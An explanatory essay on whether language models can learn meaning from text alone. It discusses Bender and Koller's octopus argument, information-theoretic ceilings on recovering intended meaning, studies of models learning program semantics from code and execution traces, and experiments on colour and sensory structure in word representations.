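Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People connected the words to the world when they wrote the text, and the models use the result. Floridi and colleagues call an answer sound if every claim a reader takes from it is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable sources. By that standard, an octopus with access to a good library could give sound answers about coconuts without having seen one.

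### How small an anchor would be enough

Michael grants that the octopus lacks something and asks how much. Statistical programs often infer things that nobody observed directly. A hidden Markov model, for example, treats a series of observations as the result of a series of hidden states, and it can sometimes recover those states from the observations alone. Someone then only has to match the model's states to the real ones.

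Michael applies this to colour words. Suppose the octopus has learned from the messages where every colour word falls on three scales, from light to dark, from warm to cool and from vivid to washed out, without knowing what any of these scales looks like. It then follows the cable to the surface and asks A to show it what "light", "warm", "vivid" and their opposites mean. It can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that it learned the word's meaning partly underwater and partly on land.

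In this example, the octopus learned very little on land. There are 48 ways to match three verbal scales to three visual ones if each can run in either direction, so A's demonstration supplies less than six bits. The octopus learned everything else about "lavender" and every other colour word from the messages. This assumes that three scales are enough to describe colour and that the octopus has eyes like A's.

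Bender accepted some of this in a discussion that Michael quotes. She said that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle combine it with the patterns in language and get a long way. Michael concludes that the argument supports a weaker claim than Bender and Koller's: text lacks some necessary part of meaning but might contain most of it. The linguist Christopher Potts has also moved towards this view. In Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, he describes "a lot of evidence" that language models are learning to map words to concepts that people would recognise. He adds that this would not make the models more trustworthy, since people have such concepts too and are not always trustworthy.

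The octopus may even be able to link some messages to the world without leaving the water. In the teaching materials *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) asks students what the octopus could learn from the tides, or from differences between the messages sent in daylight and in the dark. If A and B write "good morning" only when the water is getting lighter, the octopus can connect the phrase to the light, just like the learner who looks out of the window in the day-night game.

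Guerzhoy also suggests that the octopus could choose the simplest theory of the island world that explains the messages, as astronomers do with the movements of the planets. A preference for simple theories is an inductive bias, and without one the octopus would have endless theories to choose from. But this preference cannot help it choose between equally simple theories, such as "circle means day" and "circle means night." Astronomers also know which lights in the sky their theories are about, whereas the octopus would have to work out what the messages are about.

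The text is also an uneven record of the world. Michael notes that people often mention what is unusual and leave out what is obvious, so "pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". A clever learner might correct for this, but correcting for never having intervened in the world is harder. The octopus only listens, so it may mistake a coincidence for a cause, and its predictions could then fail when something rare becomes common. The networks trained on coloured digits failed in this way when the relation between colour and label changed.

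### What language models have shown so far

Bender and Koller tried two of their examples on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Given the words "Three plus five equals", it produced five continuations. Four began with the numbers seven, six, ten and five, and the other didn't begin with a number. Asked how to fight off a bear with sticks, it gave no usable advice, and one continuation recommended punching the bear and running to the store. Bender and Koller wrote that GPT-2 could not do the sum and that they would argue the same of "any pure LM".

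The prediction about arithmetic was wrong. By July 2020, the blogger Gwern Branwen had tried Bender and Koller's examples on GPT-3, a larger model that had also learned only by predicting text. Michael reports that GPT-3 got arithmetic questions right and, after careful prompting, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Guerzhoy cites later experiments in which small networks learned to add whole numbers, and thinks Bender and Koller underestimated what a good inductive bias can do.

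Arithmetic, however, is the easiest case for a text-only learner. "Three plus five equals eight" states a relation among number words, and a learner can check its idea of addition against thousands of similar sentences without counting anything. The answer is in the data, as in the dot game. GPT-3's advice about bears may have come from wildlife guides in its training data, which the octopus never had. Neither result shows that a text-only model could recognise a coconut.

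The evidence from translation is also hard to interpret. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they added that accurate translation might not require understanding. A critic could use the same reasoning to dismiss any success. Michael notes a related difficulty with a claim Koller defended in discussion, that unrestricted conversation would *eventually* expose a text-only learner. No list of tests that a model has passed can refute that claim.

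Today's models pass far harder tests, but they don't settle the argument, because the best ones have learned from more than text. Cheng and Cotterell mention human ratings of models' answers as the most prominent addition, and many models also train on images. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, count both human ratings and the use of software tools as kinds of grounding. Bender and Koller said from the start that a model with data of this kind might learn meaning. The success of such models is therefore compatible with their argument but doesn't confirm it, because it doesn't show that the images or ratings were necessary. Researchers would need to test that by comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the additional data.

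Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 experiment in which language models passed the Turing test, meaning that people who chatted with them could not reliably tell them from humans. They take this as proof that statistics about text are enough to produce convincing language without grounding. But developers train chatbots with human ratings, which Ma and Narayanan themselves count as grounding.

### A ceiling on recovering what someone meant

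Cheng and Cotterell study how even a reader who knows a language perfectly can be unable to tell what a particular sentence was meant to convey. Their theorems assume nothing about how the reader learned the language, and in their experiments the program that guesses the meaning trains on examples labeled with the correct answers. Their reader lacks information needed to identify the intended meaning, which is a different problem from that of Bender and Koller's octopus, whose text leaves open which words correspond to which things in the world.

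They start from their formula H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U). An utterance U leaves some uncertainty about its meaning M, and the formula splits this into the uncertainty that remains once the context C is known and the uncertainty that knowing the context removes. They assume that people in the same situation usually understand one another, so the first part is small.

The next step turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Let Z be whatever a program computes from the utterance, such as the internal activations of a language model. By the data processing inequality, Z cannot leave less uncertainty about the meaning than the utterance itself, so H(M | Z) ≥ H(M | U). Fano's inequality, which put a ceiling on the uncertainty in digit labels, now works in the other direction. If there are K possible meanings and the program is wrong with probability e, then

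H(M | U) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is again the entropy of a yes-or-no event. A program with a very low error rate would make the right-hand side too small. Cheng and Cotterell write the result in terms of p_e, which in their paper is the probability of being *correct*, so p_e = 1 − e:

p_e ≤ 1 − [H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U) − h(p_e)] / log₂(K − 1)

Since p_e appears on both sides of the inequality, they solve numerically for the largest value that satisfies it. That value is the ceiling on accuracy for any program that sees only the utterance, however much text it has learned from.

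The true limit can be well below this ceiling. Suppose there are ten equally likely meanings and the words always narrow them down to two, which are still equally likely. The remaining uncertainty is one bit, and nobody can do better than 50%. For one bit and ten meanings, Fano's inequality requires

1 ≤ h(e) + e log₂ 9

which is true whenever e is at least 0.135. The ceiling is therefore about 86%. It is valid, because 50% is less than 86%, but it is loose.

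The gap arises because the inequality uses only the amount of uncertainty, not how the probability is spread across the meanings. If the words made one meaning 86.5% likely and the other nine 1.5% each, the remaining uncertainty would also be one bit, and a reader who always chose the likeliest meaning would be right 86.5% of the time. With one bit left and ten possible meanings, the best achievable accuracy can be between 50% and about 86%.

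Cheng and Cotterell first tried the theorem on six artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen words. Ten of the words each name one meaning directly. The other five work like a cipher with the context as the key. For instance, word 11 stands for meaning 3 in context 2 and meaning 4 in context 3. Without the context, all ten meanings are equally likely for such a word.

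The languages differ in how often speakers use the direct words. If they do so 60% of the time, a reader without the context can be right on 60% of utterances plus a tenth of the rest, or 64% in total. Fano's inequality gives a ceiling of about 80%. In all six languages, a small neural network that received only the words stayed below the ceiling. Because the ceiling follows from a theorem, the network could have exceeded it only through luck in the test sample, so such experiments can only show how close real programs come to it.

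### Dropped pronouns and shades of colour

The ceiling for the Mandarin subtitles came from the same method. Cheng and Cotterell give it as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another. The models scored little better than the rule that copies a visible pronoun and otherwise guesses "I", which scored 0.85. Copying is right on the 79.7% of lines with a visible pronoun, so guessing "I" must be right on about a quarter of the others. A program would have to be right on about two-thirds of those others to reach 0.93.

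Three of the six models were trained on images as well as text, but this gave them no clear advantage. Training on images of people offering each other chewing gum does not help a model that receives only the words "have chewing gum?"

A program could in principle exceed the 93% ceiling by making good use of the other words in the line. Cheng and Cotterell's calculation seems to leave those words out, since it counts only 13 possible utterances, the twelve pronouns and the blank. But the other words can be informative. "Have chewing gum?" is a question, and people ask others what they have more often than they ask themselves. The figure is therefore a limit for a reader who sees only whether there is a pronoun and which one it is.

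To study meanings that vary continuously, Cheng and Cotterell used a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same three coloured squares. The speaker describes one, for example as "darkish red", and the listener clicks on the square they think the speaker means. The researchers kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They gave the same six models the descriptions alone and trained a small network to estimate the colour from each model's activations.

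Because colours are continuous, an estimate didn't have to match exactly to count as correct, only come close enough. Each colour has three coordinates between 0 and 1, and in the main test the estimate had to be within a distance of 0.2. The calculated ceiling was 0.70, and every model scored below it. The listeners had been right every time in these rounds, but their task was easier because they only had to choose among three squares. With other squares on the screen, the same words could have referred to a noticeably different red.

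To apply Fano's inequality here, Cheng and Cotterell divide the colour space into cells and ask how well anyone could identify the right cell from the description. The number of cells grows as the permitted error shrinks, from two at a distance of 0.75 to 3,253 at 0.01. Their proof assumes that an estimate close to the true colour always falls in the same cell as that colour, but this can fail near a boundary. Suppose two cells meet at 0.30 on a scale and the permitted error is 0.1. If the true value is equally likely to be 0.29 or 0.31, an estimate of 0.30 is always within the permitted error, even though nobody could tell which cell is right.

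The 0.70 figure also depends on how well a classifier predicted the cells, because there were too many different descriptions to calculate the uncertainty directly. The figure is better treated as a rough estimate than as a proven limit.

Cheng and Cotterell think the strongest models, which they could not test, might come closer to the ceilings. They also measured only whether someone could extract the meaning from a model's activations. A model might hold that information without using it in its answers.

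The most important limit on both experiments is that the models received each utterance without the earlier conversation. If the previous subtitle were "My breath smells of garlic", the meaning of "have chewing gum?" would be much clearer. The theorem would still hold if U were the whole script, but H(M | U) would be smaller and the ceiling higher. Cheng and Cotterell leave the question of how much context helps to later research.

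## Learning what programs do from their text

A listener needs to know the situation to understand "have chewing gum?", but a computer program is meant to do the same thing wherever it runs. Bender and Koller therefore also apply their argument to programming languages, where meaning is easier to define. They define a program's meaning as the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. A program that doubles numbers, for instance, maps 4 to 8 and 7 to 14.

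Bender and Koller imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, with no sample inputs or outputs and no compiler, the software that turns code into instructions a machine can run. Someone then shows the model a program and asks what the program would output. Bender and Koller think the model could not answer, because nothing in its training data shows how to execute a program.

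The octopus in the story could not pick out a coconut because coconuts are not text, but a program's output usually is text. The target in this version of the argument is therefore a relation between strings, and the dispute is about whether code alone determines that relation.

### Tests that state results

Real code often includes the results it should produce, because programmers write *unit tests*, short pieces of code that check whether the rest works. In Python, the line `assert double(4) == 8` stops the program with an error unless the two sides are equal. Programmers usually fix whatever makes a test fail, so most assertions in published code are true and link the code's text to what it does when run.

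Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably work out the meaning of Java from such tests. But they say its developer would first have to equip the learner to identify and interpret the tests, and the learner would then have partial grounding as well as form.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far assertions could take a learner that had as many as it wanted. They use four definitions:

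- The *denotation* of an expression is its value in a given context, where the context is the text before and after it. In a language of sums, the denotation of 2+6 is 8. An expression that makes no sense in a context has a special null value there.
- A language is *strongly transparent* if each expression has the same value in every context where it makes sense. The language of sums is strongly transparent. Python is not, because `x` is 2 after the line `x = 2` and 5 after `x = 5`.
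- The *assertion oracle* is an imaginary source that says whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.
- *Emulation* requires two programs. One of them can question the oracle, and it turns each expression into a representation, such as a number. The other has no access to the oracle. It receives two representations and a context, and must decide whether the expressions have the same value there.

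The same pair of programs must work for every language in some class, since a learner does not know in advance which language it will encounter. The oracle gives a learner far more information than any real collection of code. Merrill and colleagues chose it as an upper bound, assuming that string frequencies in a huge body of text could carry at most the same information.

### When values never depend on context

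Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is possible for all strongly transparent languages. Their proof is a procedure of a few lines:

1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first.
2. Ask the oracle about each string in turn, until one has the same value as the expression.
3. Return that string's position in the list.

If the expressions are sums written with the ten digits and a plus sign, for example, the list starts with the empty string at position 0, "0" at position 1, "1" at position 2, and so on. For the expression 2+2, the oracle returns "no" until the procedure reaches "4", at position 5. The expressions 1+3 and 4 also get the number 5, so the other program only has to check whether two numbers are the same. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself. Under strong transparency, two expressions with the same value on their own also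 have the same value in every context where both make sense.

A procedure can identify which expressions are equal without identifying their values, just as the network sorted MNIST digits into ten groups without learning the groups' names. But here the first string equal to 2+2 is "4", which is how people write the answer, so the procedure is in effect doing sums.

It is also far too slow to be practical. Reaching the ten-digit number 1234567890 would take more than five billion questions. The theorem shows that the assertions contain the answer, but not that any practical learner would find it.

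### The hidden number

For their negative result, Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages based on Python. A typical program looks like this:

```
def leq():
    return 10 < M
print(leq())
```

The number 10 changes from program to program. M is the same throughout a language and may be any whole number or infinity, but the learner is not given its value. The learner must decide whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`, which it does whenever the number in the program is less than M.

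Suppose the learner asks the oracle about programs containing 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the answer is yes each time. These answers fit both an infinite M and M = 1,000,001, which give different results for a program containing 2,000,000. Asking more questions doesn't help, because adding one to the largest number tried always gives another value of M that fits. A learner that stops after finitely many questions will build the same representations for both languages and be wrong about at least one of them. Emulation is therefore impossible for this family.

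Merrill and colleagues add the qualification, in a footnote, that the learner can use binary search if the numbers in the programs have an upper limit. The learner asks about the middle of the remaining range each time. For numbers up to a million, 20 questions are enough to find M or to establish that it is above the limit. The number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of digits in the limit.

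Binary search works because one answer settles many cases. If 1,000 is less than M, for example, so is every smaller number. Merrill and colleagues mention another version in which M is a finite list and the program checks whether a number is on it. An answer about one number would then reveal nothing about the others, so the learner would have to try every number.

The theorem rules out a learner that stops asking and is then right about programs of any size. It does not rule out one that is right about every program up to a given size, or one that makes occasional mistakes, because emulation is defined to allow no mistakes. M is identifiable, because unlimited assertions would determine its value. A learner could assume that M is infinite until it found a counterexample and then search for the exact value. Its answer would eventually be right and stay right, but if M were infinite, the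 learner could never be sure.

Someone who could run the Python programs as well as read them would face the same problem, because each program would print True or False for one number, which the oracle already supplies. Merrill and colleagues present the theorem as strengthening Bender and Koller's case, but the obstacle in their example is the finite number of observations, not the restriction to text.

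Another of their results, in an appendix, concerns text by many authors who disagree. If two expressions count as equal whenever any one author would treat them as equal, a learner may be unable to determine which expressions match, even with unlimited assertions. Something similar happens with Python, where 3/2 is 1 in version 2 and 1.5 in version 3. A learner reading both kinds of code would need to work out which version each file uses.

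Merrill and colleagues do not claim to have proved anything about natural languages. They expect the added complexity of a language like English to make its meaning harder to learn, if anything.

### A robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested what a real model learns. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid with obstacles. Their programs had no loops or conditions, only five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

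The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations. For each program, they drew five random 8-by-8 grids and ran the program on them. Each training example gave the five grids before and after the run as text, followed by the program. They then trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch, solely to predict the next symbol.

In the test, the model received grids from programs it had not seen and had to write a program that turned each starting grid into the right final grid. Its success rate was about 10% halfway through training, about 25% three-quarters of the way through, and 92.4% at the end.

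Jin and Rinard also tested whether the model tracked the robot's state while writing a program. The training examples show the grid before and after a whole program but never in between. They recorded the model's internal activations as it wrote each operation, then trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from them which way the robot would be facing at that point, how far it would be from its start and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The best probe scored 82.3%, averaged over the three features. In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose along with the model's success at writing programs.

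However, the activations might contain only a list of the operations so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from that list. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed what the operations mean, recalculated where the robot would be, and trained new probes on the *same* activations. If the activations held only a list, the new meanings should be as easy to learn as the original ones. In the "flipped" version, the left and right turn operations swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, every operation does something different. For example, "move" turns the robot left.

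| Probe | Original meanings | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small network, one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Small network, two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The original meanings gave the best score with every probe, which is evidence that the model represents something about what the operations do, though it is less clear how much. The adversarial scores are hard to compare with the originals because four of the five operations now turn the robot instead of two, which may make its direction harder to follow regardless of what the model has learned. The flipped meanings are closer to the originals in difficulty, but they scored only 1.7 points lower with the strongest probe. One would also expect a small gap if the model does track the robot, since a probe could get the flipped path by reflecting the real one.

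Jin and Rinard also report signs that the model represents robot states that the program has not yet reached. The best probe for the state two operations ahead scored 77.3%, but assuming that the current state would not change scored 75.6%. That assumption scored higher than the probe for the state one operation ahead.

The experiment does not test Bender and Koller's Java example, because the training texts included inputs and outputs. Each text used about 640 symbols for its ten grids of 64 squares and at most ten or so for the program. But the experiment does undermine the reply about unit tests. Nobody equipped the model to interpret the grids as the results of running a program, and it learned to use them just by predicting the next symbol. However, the training texts were much tidier than the code on GitHub, since each one had five pairs of grids followed by a correct program.

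### Training on execution traces

Meta has measured how much a model gains from seeing what code does when it runs. *CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, which learned partly from *execution traces*. A trace lists each line the computer executes as a program runs and the values of the variables at that point. Meta collected traces of more than 120 million Python functions.

The team also trained four smaller models, with 8 billion parameters each, that differed in the data they received during the last seventh of training. The table shows their results on two tests. In CruxEval, the model gets a short Python function and an input, and has to predict the output. In SWE-bench Verified, it has to fix problems in real software.

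| Additional training data | Outputs predicted correctly | Software problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three kinds | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Records of code changes on GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and records of AI agents working on software | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Adding traces cut the error rate in predicting outputs from 55.4% to 26.1%, but the models without traces were already right about 45% of the time. This suggests that people have written down a good deal about what code does. It does not refute Bender and Koller, because ordinary collections of code include tests, comments and worked examples, which their imaginary training data left out.

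The traces made no difference to fixing software. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* that including traces in a model's training raised its scores on two code-writing tests by less than two points at best. Programmers and AI agents have less need to predict code's output when they can run it.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also compared different ways of learning from execution. The language model Llama 3.1 8B predicted 37.8% of CruxEval outputs correctly without extra training, 49.3% after training on inputs and final outputs, and up to 79.7% after training on traces. Better data explains only part of the last figure, because the model trained on traces also writes out the values of the variables line by line before it answers, while the one trained on inputs and final outputs has to answer at once. One version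 that worked step by step carried out a program that counts in binary by making 14,055 correct predictions in a row.

Later studies extend this work. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models to predict the state a program will reach after a programmer's command, such as running to a chosen line. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains models to write solutions to programming problems and to predict what those solutions would output.

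The strongest models can now predict much of what a program does without running it. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) reports tests on 371 programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. With its reasoning set to high, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 93.0% of outputs correctly for inputs that needed a shorter run, and 77.0% for inputs that needed a longer run of the same programs. It got 65.5% right when it had to give the values of variables partway through a longer run. The two output scores fell to 46.2% and 32.9% when its reasoning was set to the minimum. Newer models may well do better, but an interpreter already gets all of these right.

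### Rewards from tests

Developers also train models by running the programs that the models write. The model writes several programs for the same problem, a computer runs them against tests, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the ones that passed. Meta's team had CWM attempt each problem eight times.

A pass or fail result gives at most one bit of information, and none if the model always fails. In the later stages of training, Meta therefore kept mainly problems that the model solved between 10% and 70% of the time. A trace gives much more information, because it shows what happened at every line. *CodeRL+* (2025) combines the two by rewarding the model for passing tests and also training it on how programs behave as they run.

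Test results are also useful after training. Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, used compiler errors and failing tests to train a small coding model, then gave it 26 C++ tasks. It solved 45.2% on the first attempt and 61.5% after a second attempt with the test results visible.

### When the symbols change their meaning

Training teaches a model what symbols such as + usually do. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when those symbols do something else, in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave 11 models programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules for executing them. Then they changed the rules so that + meant subtraction, < meant "greater than", and so on.

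One open model with 70 billion parameters worked out the final results of short programs correctly 88% of the time with ordinary rules, but 2% of the time with the swapped rules. When the researchers replaced the usual symbols with letters from an ancient Caucasian script, it got 58%. The model could follow unfamiliar rules fairly often when the symbols were new to it, but hardly ever when it had already learned another meaning for them. This resembles the errors that turned "Mooss" into "Moose".

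The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 100% with the ordinary rules and 97% with the swapped ones, so the weakness is not universal. But on long, randomly generated programs, its score fell from 69% to 26%. Marinov (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, later found that open-source coding models also rely on what they learned in training when judging whether a program is valid under a given set of rules.

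### An unlimited supply of labels

Programs are an unusually favourable case because researchers can label as many examples as they want by running each program and recording what it does with a given input. The result is also text, so it can go straight into the training data. By contrast, a model that cannot read Khmer needs transcriptions from people who can, and a codebreaker has to hope that someone wrote down a decipherment.

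Software can also generate the inputs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million executions without hand-written tests by using a language model and a program that generates varied inputs. Meta's training system runs tens of thousands of pieces of code per second.

Code files from the internet often depend on other files that are missing, and some programs give different results each time they run. Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, had a language model rewrite 4 million files so that they would run and record a trace of what they did. They ran each file three times and discarded any with empty or inconsistent traces, which left about 1.3 million.

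Even perfect results cover only the inputs that someone has tried. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) notes that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs. Suppose a hidden program turns 0 into 0, 1 into 1 and 2 into 4. It might calculate x², but x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) gives the same three results. A learner can prefer the simpler formula, which is an inductive bias, or it can test the input 3, where the formulas give 9 and 15. The paper's method does both, using a language model to judge which programs are likely and then choosing informative inputs to try. On most of the models tested, this was more accurate than leaving the choices to the language model alone, by up to 22 percentage points.

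Running a program in an interpreter does not show what the program was supposed to do. If someone asks for a program that sorts surnames alphabetically, running it will show where it puts "van Dijk" but not whether that place is correct. Dutch directories list the name under D and Belgian ones under V, so only the person who asked can say which is right.

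## Colour words and the senses

An interpreter can show a text-only model what a program does because the program's output is text, but nothing similar can show it what lavender looks like. Michael's imaginary octopus had placed every colour word on three scales before it saw any colours. Researchers have since tested real language models on colour, sound and touch.

### Similar words for similar colours

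A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. People write about red and orange sunsets and about blue and turquoise seas. If colours that look alike tend to appear in similar sentences, the distances between their vectors should resemble the distances between the colours as people see them.

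Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They used a survey in which 51 Americans had named each of 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common names, including "turquoise" and "maroon", they averaged the colours that people had given that name. They expressed the colours in CIELAB, a system with three coordinates (light to dark, red to green and blue to yellow) in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They then put each colour word into simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and took the word's vectors from three language models trained only on text.

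Eighteen words make 153 pairs. Abdou and colleagues ranked the pairs by how similar their vectors were and again by how alike the colours look to people. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. In these sentences, the best layer of BERT, one of the three models, scored 0.24. This means the two rankings would agree about 62% of the time on which of two pairs is more alike, compared with 50% for guessing. The match is weak, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. An older method called fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, and counting which words appear within three places of a colour word scored 0.17.

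In another test, the researchers fitted a linear formula that converts word vectors into CIELAB coordinates, then used it to predict the coordinates of chips left out of the fitting. It explained about three-quarters of the variation. However, the 330 chips share only 18 names, so a chip left out usually has the same names as chips used in the fitting. Fitting the formula also required chips paired with names, and each pair is an anchor.

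Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues suggest that people name warm colours more precisely because the things they care about are more often warm-coloured, while cool colours are more common in the background. Words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well. Words that appeared more often in plain assertions, such as "the banana is yellow", did not match better, although Merrill and colleagues thought assertions might help a learner most.

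### Ratings for six senses

Later models can answer questions about how things look and sound. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from 0 to 1. The models received only descriptions of the stimuli, such as a tone's frequency or a colour's six-character web code, and three sample ratings based on human data. The table shows the best model's correlation with the human data for each kind of stimulus, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

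| Quality | Stimuli | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is low partly because people disagree about them. When the researchers split the human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at 0.63, compared with 0.95 for pitch. Four of the six sets of human data came from published studies, so the models' training data may have included them, but the data for pitch and consonants were new.

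The three highest correlations are for qualities that a number can describe, and a model can compare numbers without any information about hearing or sight. Comparing numbers does not explain every result, however. Western listeners hear two tones an octave apart as especially alike, and the models' similarity ratings also rose sharply at that interval. The models could have learned this pattern from books about music. For colours, GPT-4's correlation fell only from 0.84 to 0.79 when the researchers replaced the codes with names such as "amber" and "aqua". It scored 0.77 when it received pictures of the colours instead, although that test gave it no sample ratings as a guide.

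The researchers also asked people and models to name 330 colours in English and Russian. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 divided the blues in two when it answered in Russian, even though the colour codes were the same as in English. In English, it overused "turquoise", which was its main name for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people.

A model could get all these ratings right and still be unable to point to something red. Its ratings would place red closer to orange than to blue, but they would only describe how the three words relate to one another.

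### Whether structure can fix reference

The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that people can know the structure of the physical world but little else about it. Newman's objection also applies to a table of similarities between colour words:

1. A learner knows that some relation holds among four things in a certain pattern. For instance, the things called "red" and "orange" are close, and those called "red" and "blue" are far apart.
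2. Take any four objects, such as a spoon, a shoe, a lamp and a hat, and pair each with one of the words.
3. Define two objects as "close" whenever their words are close.
4. The four objects now have exactly the pattern in the table.

The learner can therefore infer only that there are at least four things. To infer anything about colour, it would have to identify *which* relation the table describes, such as looking alike to human eyes.

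The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a broader argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He argued that even the complete set of true sentences would not determine what the words in them refer to. His permutation argument goes like this:

1. Choose any way of swapping things in the world. For example, swap ripe tomatoes with lemons and leave everything else alone.
2. Reinterpret each name so that it refers to whatever its old referent was swapped with. "Tomatoes" now refers to lemons.
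3. Reinterpret each description in the same way. "Red" now applies to lemons, cherries and blood, but not to tomatoes.
4. "Tomatoes are red" is still true, because it now says that lemons belong to a group that includes lemons.

In symbols, if p is the swap, a is a thing and F is the group of things that a description applies to, then

a ∈ F if and only if p(a) ∈ p(F)

The same holds for relations such as "sweeter than", so every sentence keeps its truth value. A learner that knew only which sentences are true could not tell the two interpretations apart.

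In the best-known reply, the philosopher David Lewis argued in the 1980s that some groupings are more natural than others, and that words refer to the most natural groupings that fit how people use them. Red things have something in common, while a group of lemons, cherries and blood that leaves out tomatoes looks arbitrary. Putnam thought this would not help, because someone could reinterpret the sentence "words refer to natural groupings" just as they could reinterpret any other. Lewis answered that naturalness is a fact about the world that limits which interpretations are correct, not one more sentence to interpret.

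A learner's preference for natural groupings is an inductive bias, and it helps only if the groupings that seem natural to the learner also seem natural to people.

### Four colour words

Suppose that a learner has four unnamed colour samples and an instrument that measures how alike they look to people. From text, it has learned how similar the four colour words are on the same scale. This deals with Newman's objection, because the learner knows which relation both sets of figures describe. The word similarities are invented:

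| | Red | Orange | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Orange | 7 | – | 4 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 4 | – | 7 |
| Blue | 1 | 2 | 7 | – |

There are 24 ways to match four words to four samples. If the similarities among the samples have the same pattern as those among the words, two matchings fit. One is correct, and the other swaps red with blue and orange with green. The swap fits because red and orange are exactly as similar as blue and green, and red and green are exactly as similar as blue and orange. The other 22 matchings each put at least one similarity value in the wrong place. The learner therefore lacks one bit of information, as in the day-night game, and seeing any one sample with its name would identify all four.

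If the similarity of green and blue were 6 instead of 7, for both the words and the samples, exchanging the colours would put a 6 where there should be a 7. Only the correct matching would then fit, so the learner would need no anchor. But the answer would depend on a difference of one point, so an error of that size in either set of figures could lead the learner to the wrong matching.

Real colours are irregular too. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. Codebreakers who know the language of a message rely on the same kind of irregularity, since some of the language's letters occur more often than others.

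### Matching pictures to words without pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this kind of matching with real images. They used photographs in ten categories, such as cats, dogs and airplanes. For each category, they separately averaged a vision model's vectors for the photographs and a language model's vectors for the name. They then made one table of the distances between the picture averages and another of the distances between the word averages. Without using any captioned photographs, a program chose, from all the possible matchings of pictures to words, the one that made the two tables most alike.

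The best results came from DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. The program matched 80% of the categories correctly in one collection of photographs and 100% in another, where random matching would get 10%. Ji and colleagues' network had lacked the 21.8 bits of information needed to name its ten groups of digits. Here, the irregular distances between the categories supplied most or all of that amount.

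However, the researchers had first given the program the ten names and sorted the photographs into the correct categories. When an automatic method did the sorting, the best accuracy for individual photographs fell to 51.1%.

Schnaus and colleagues looked for subsets of categories on which the vision and language models agreed especially well. They needed to know the correct matching to do this. Accuracy was high for small subsets and fell for larger ones. For sets of more than 40 categories, the program's matching was no longer guaranteed to be the best one. They warn that symmetry can leave several matchings equally good, as in the table of four colours, and that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, have no clear counterpart in pictures.

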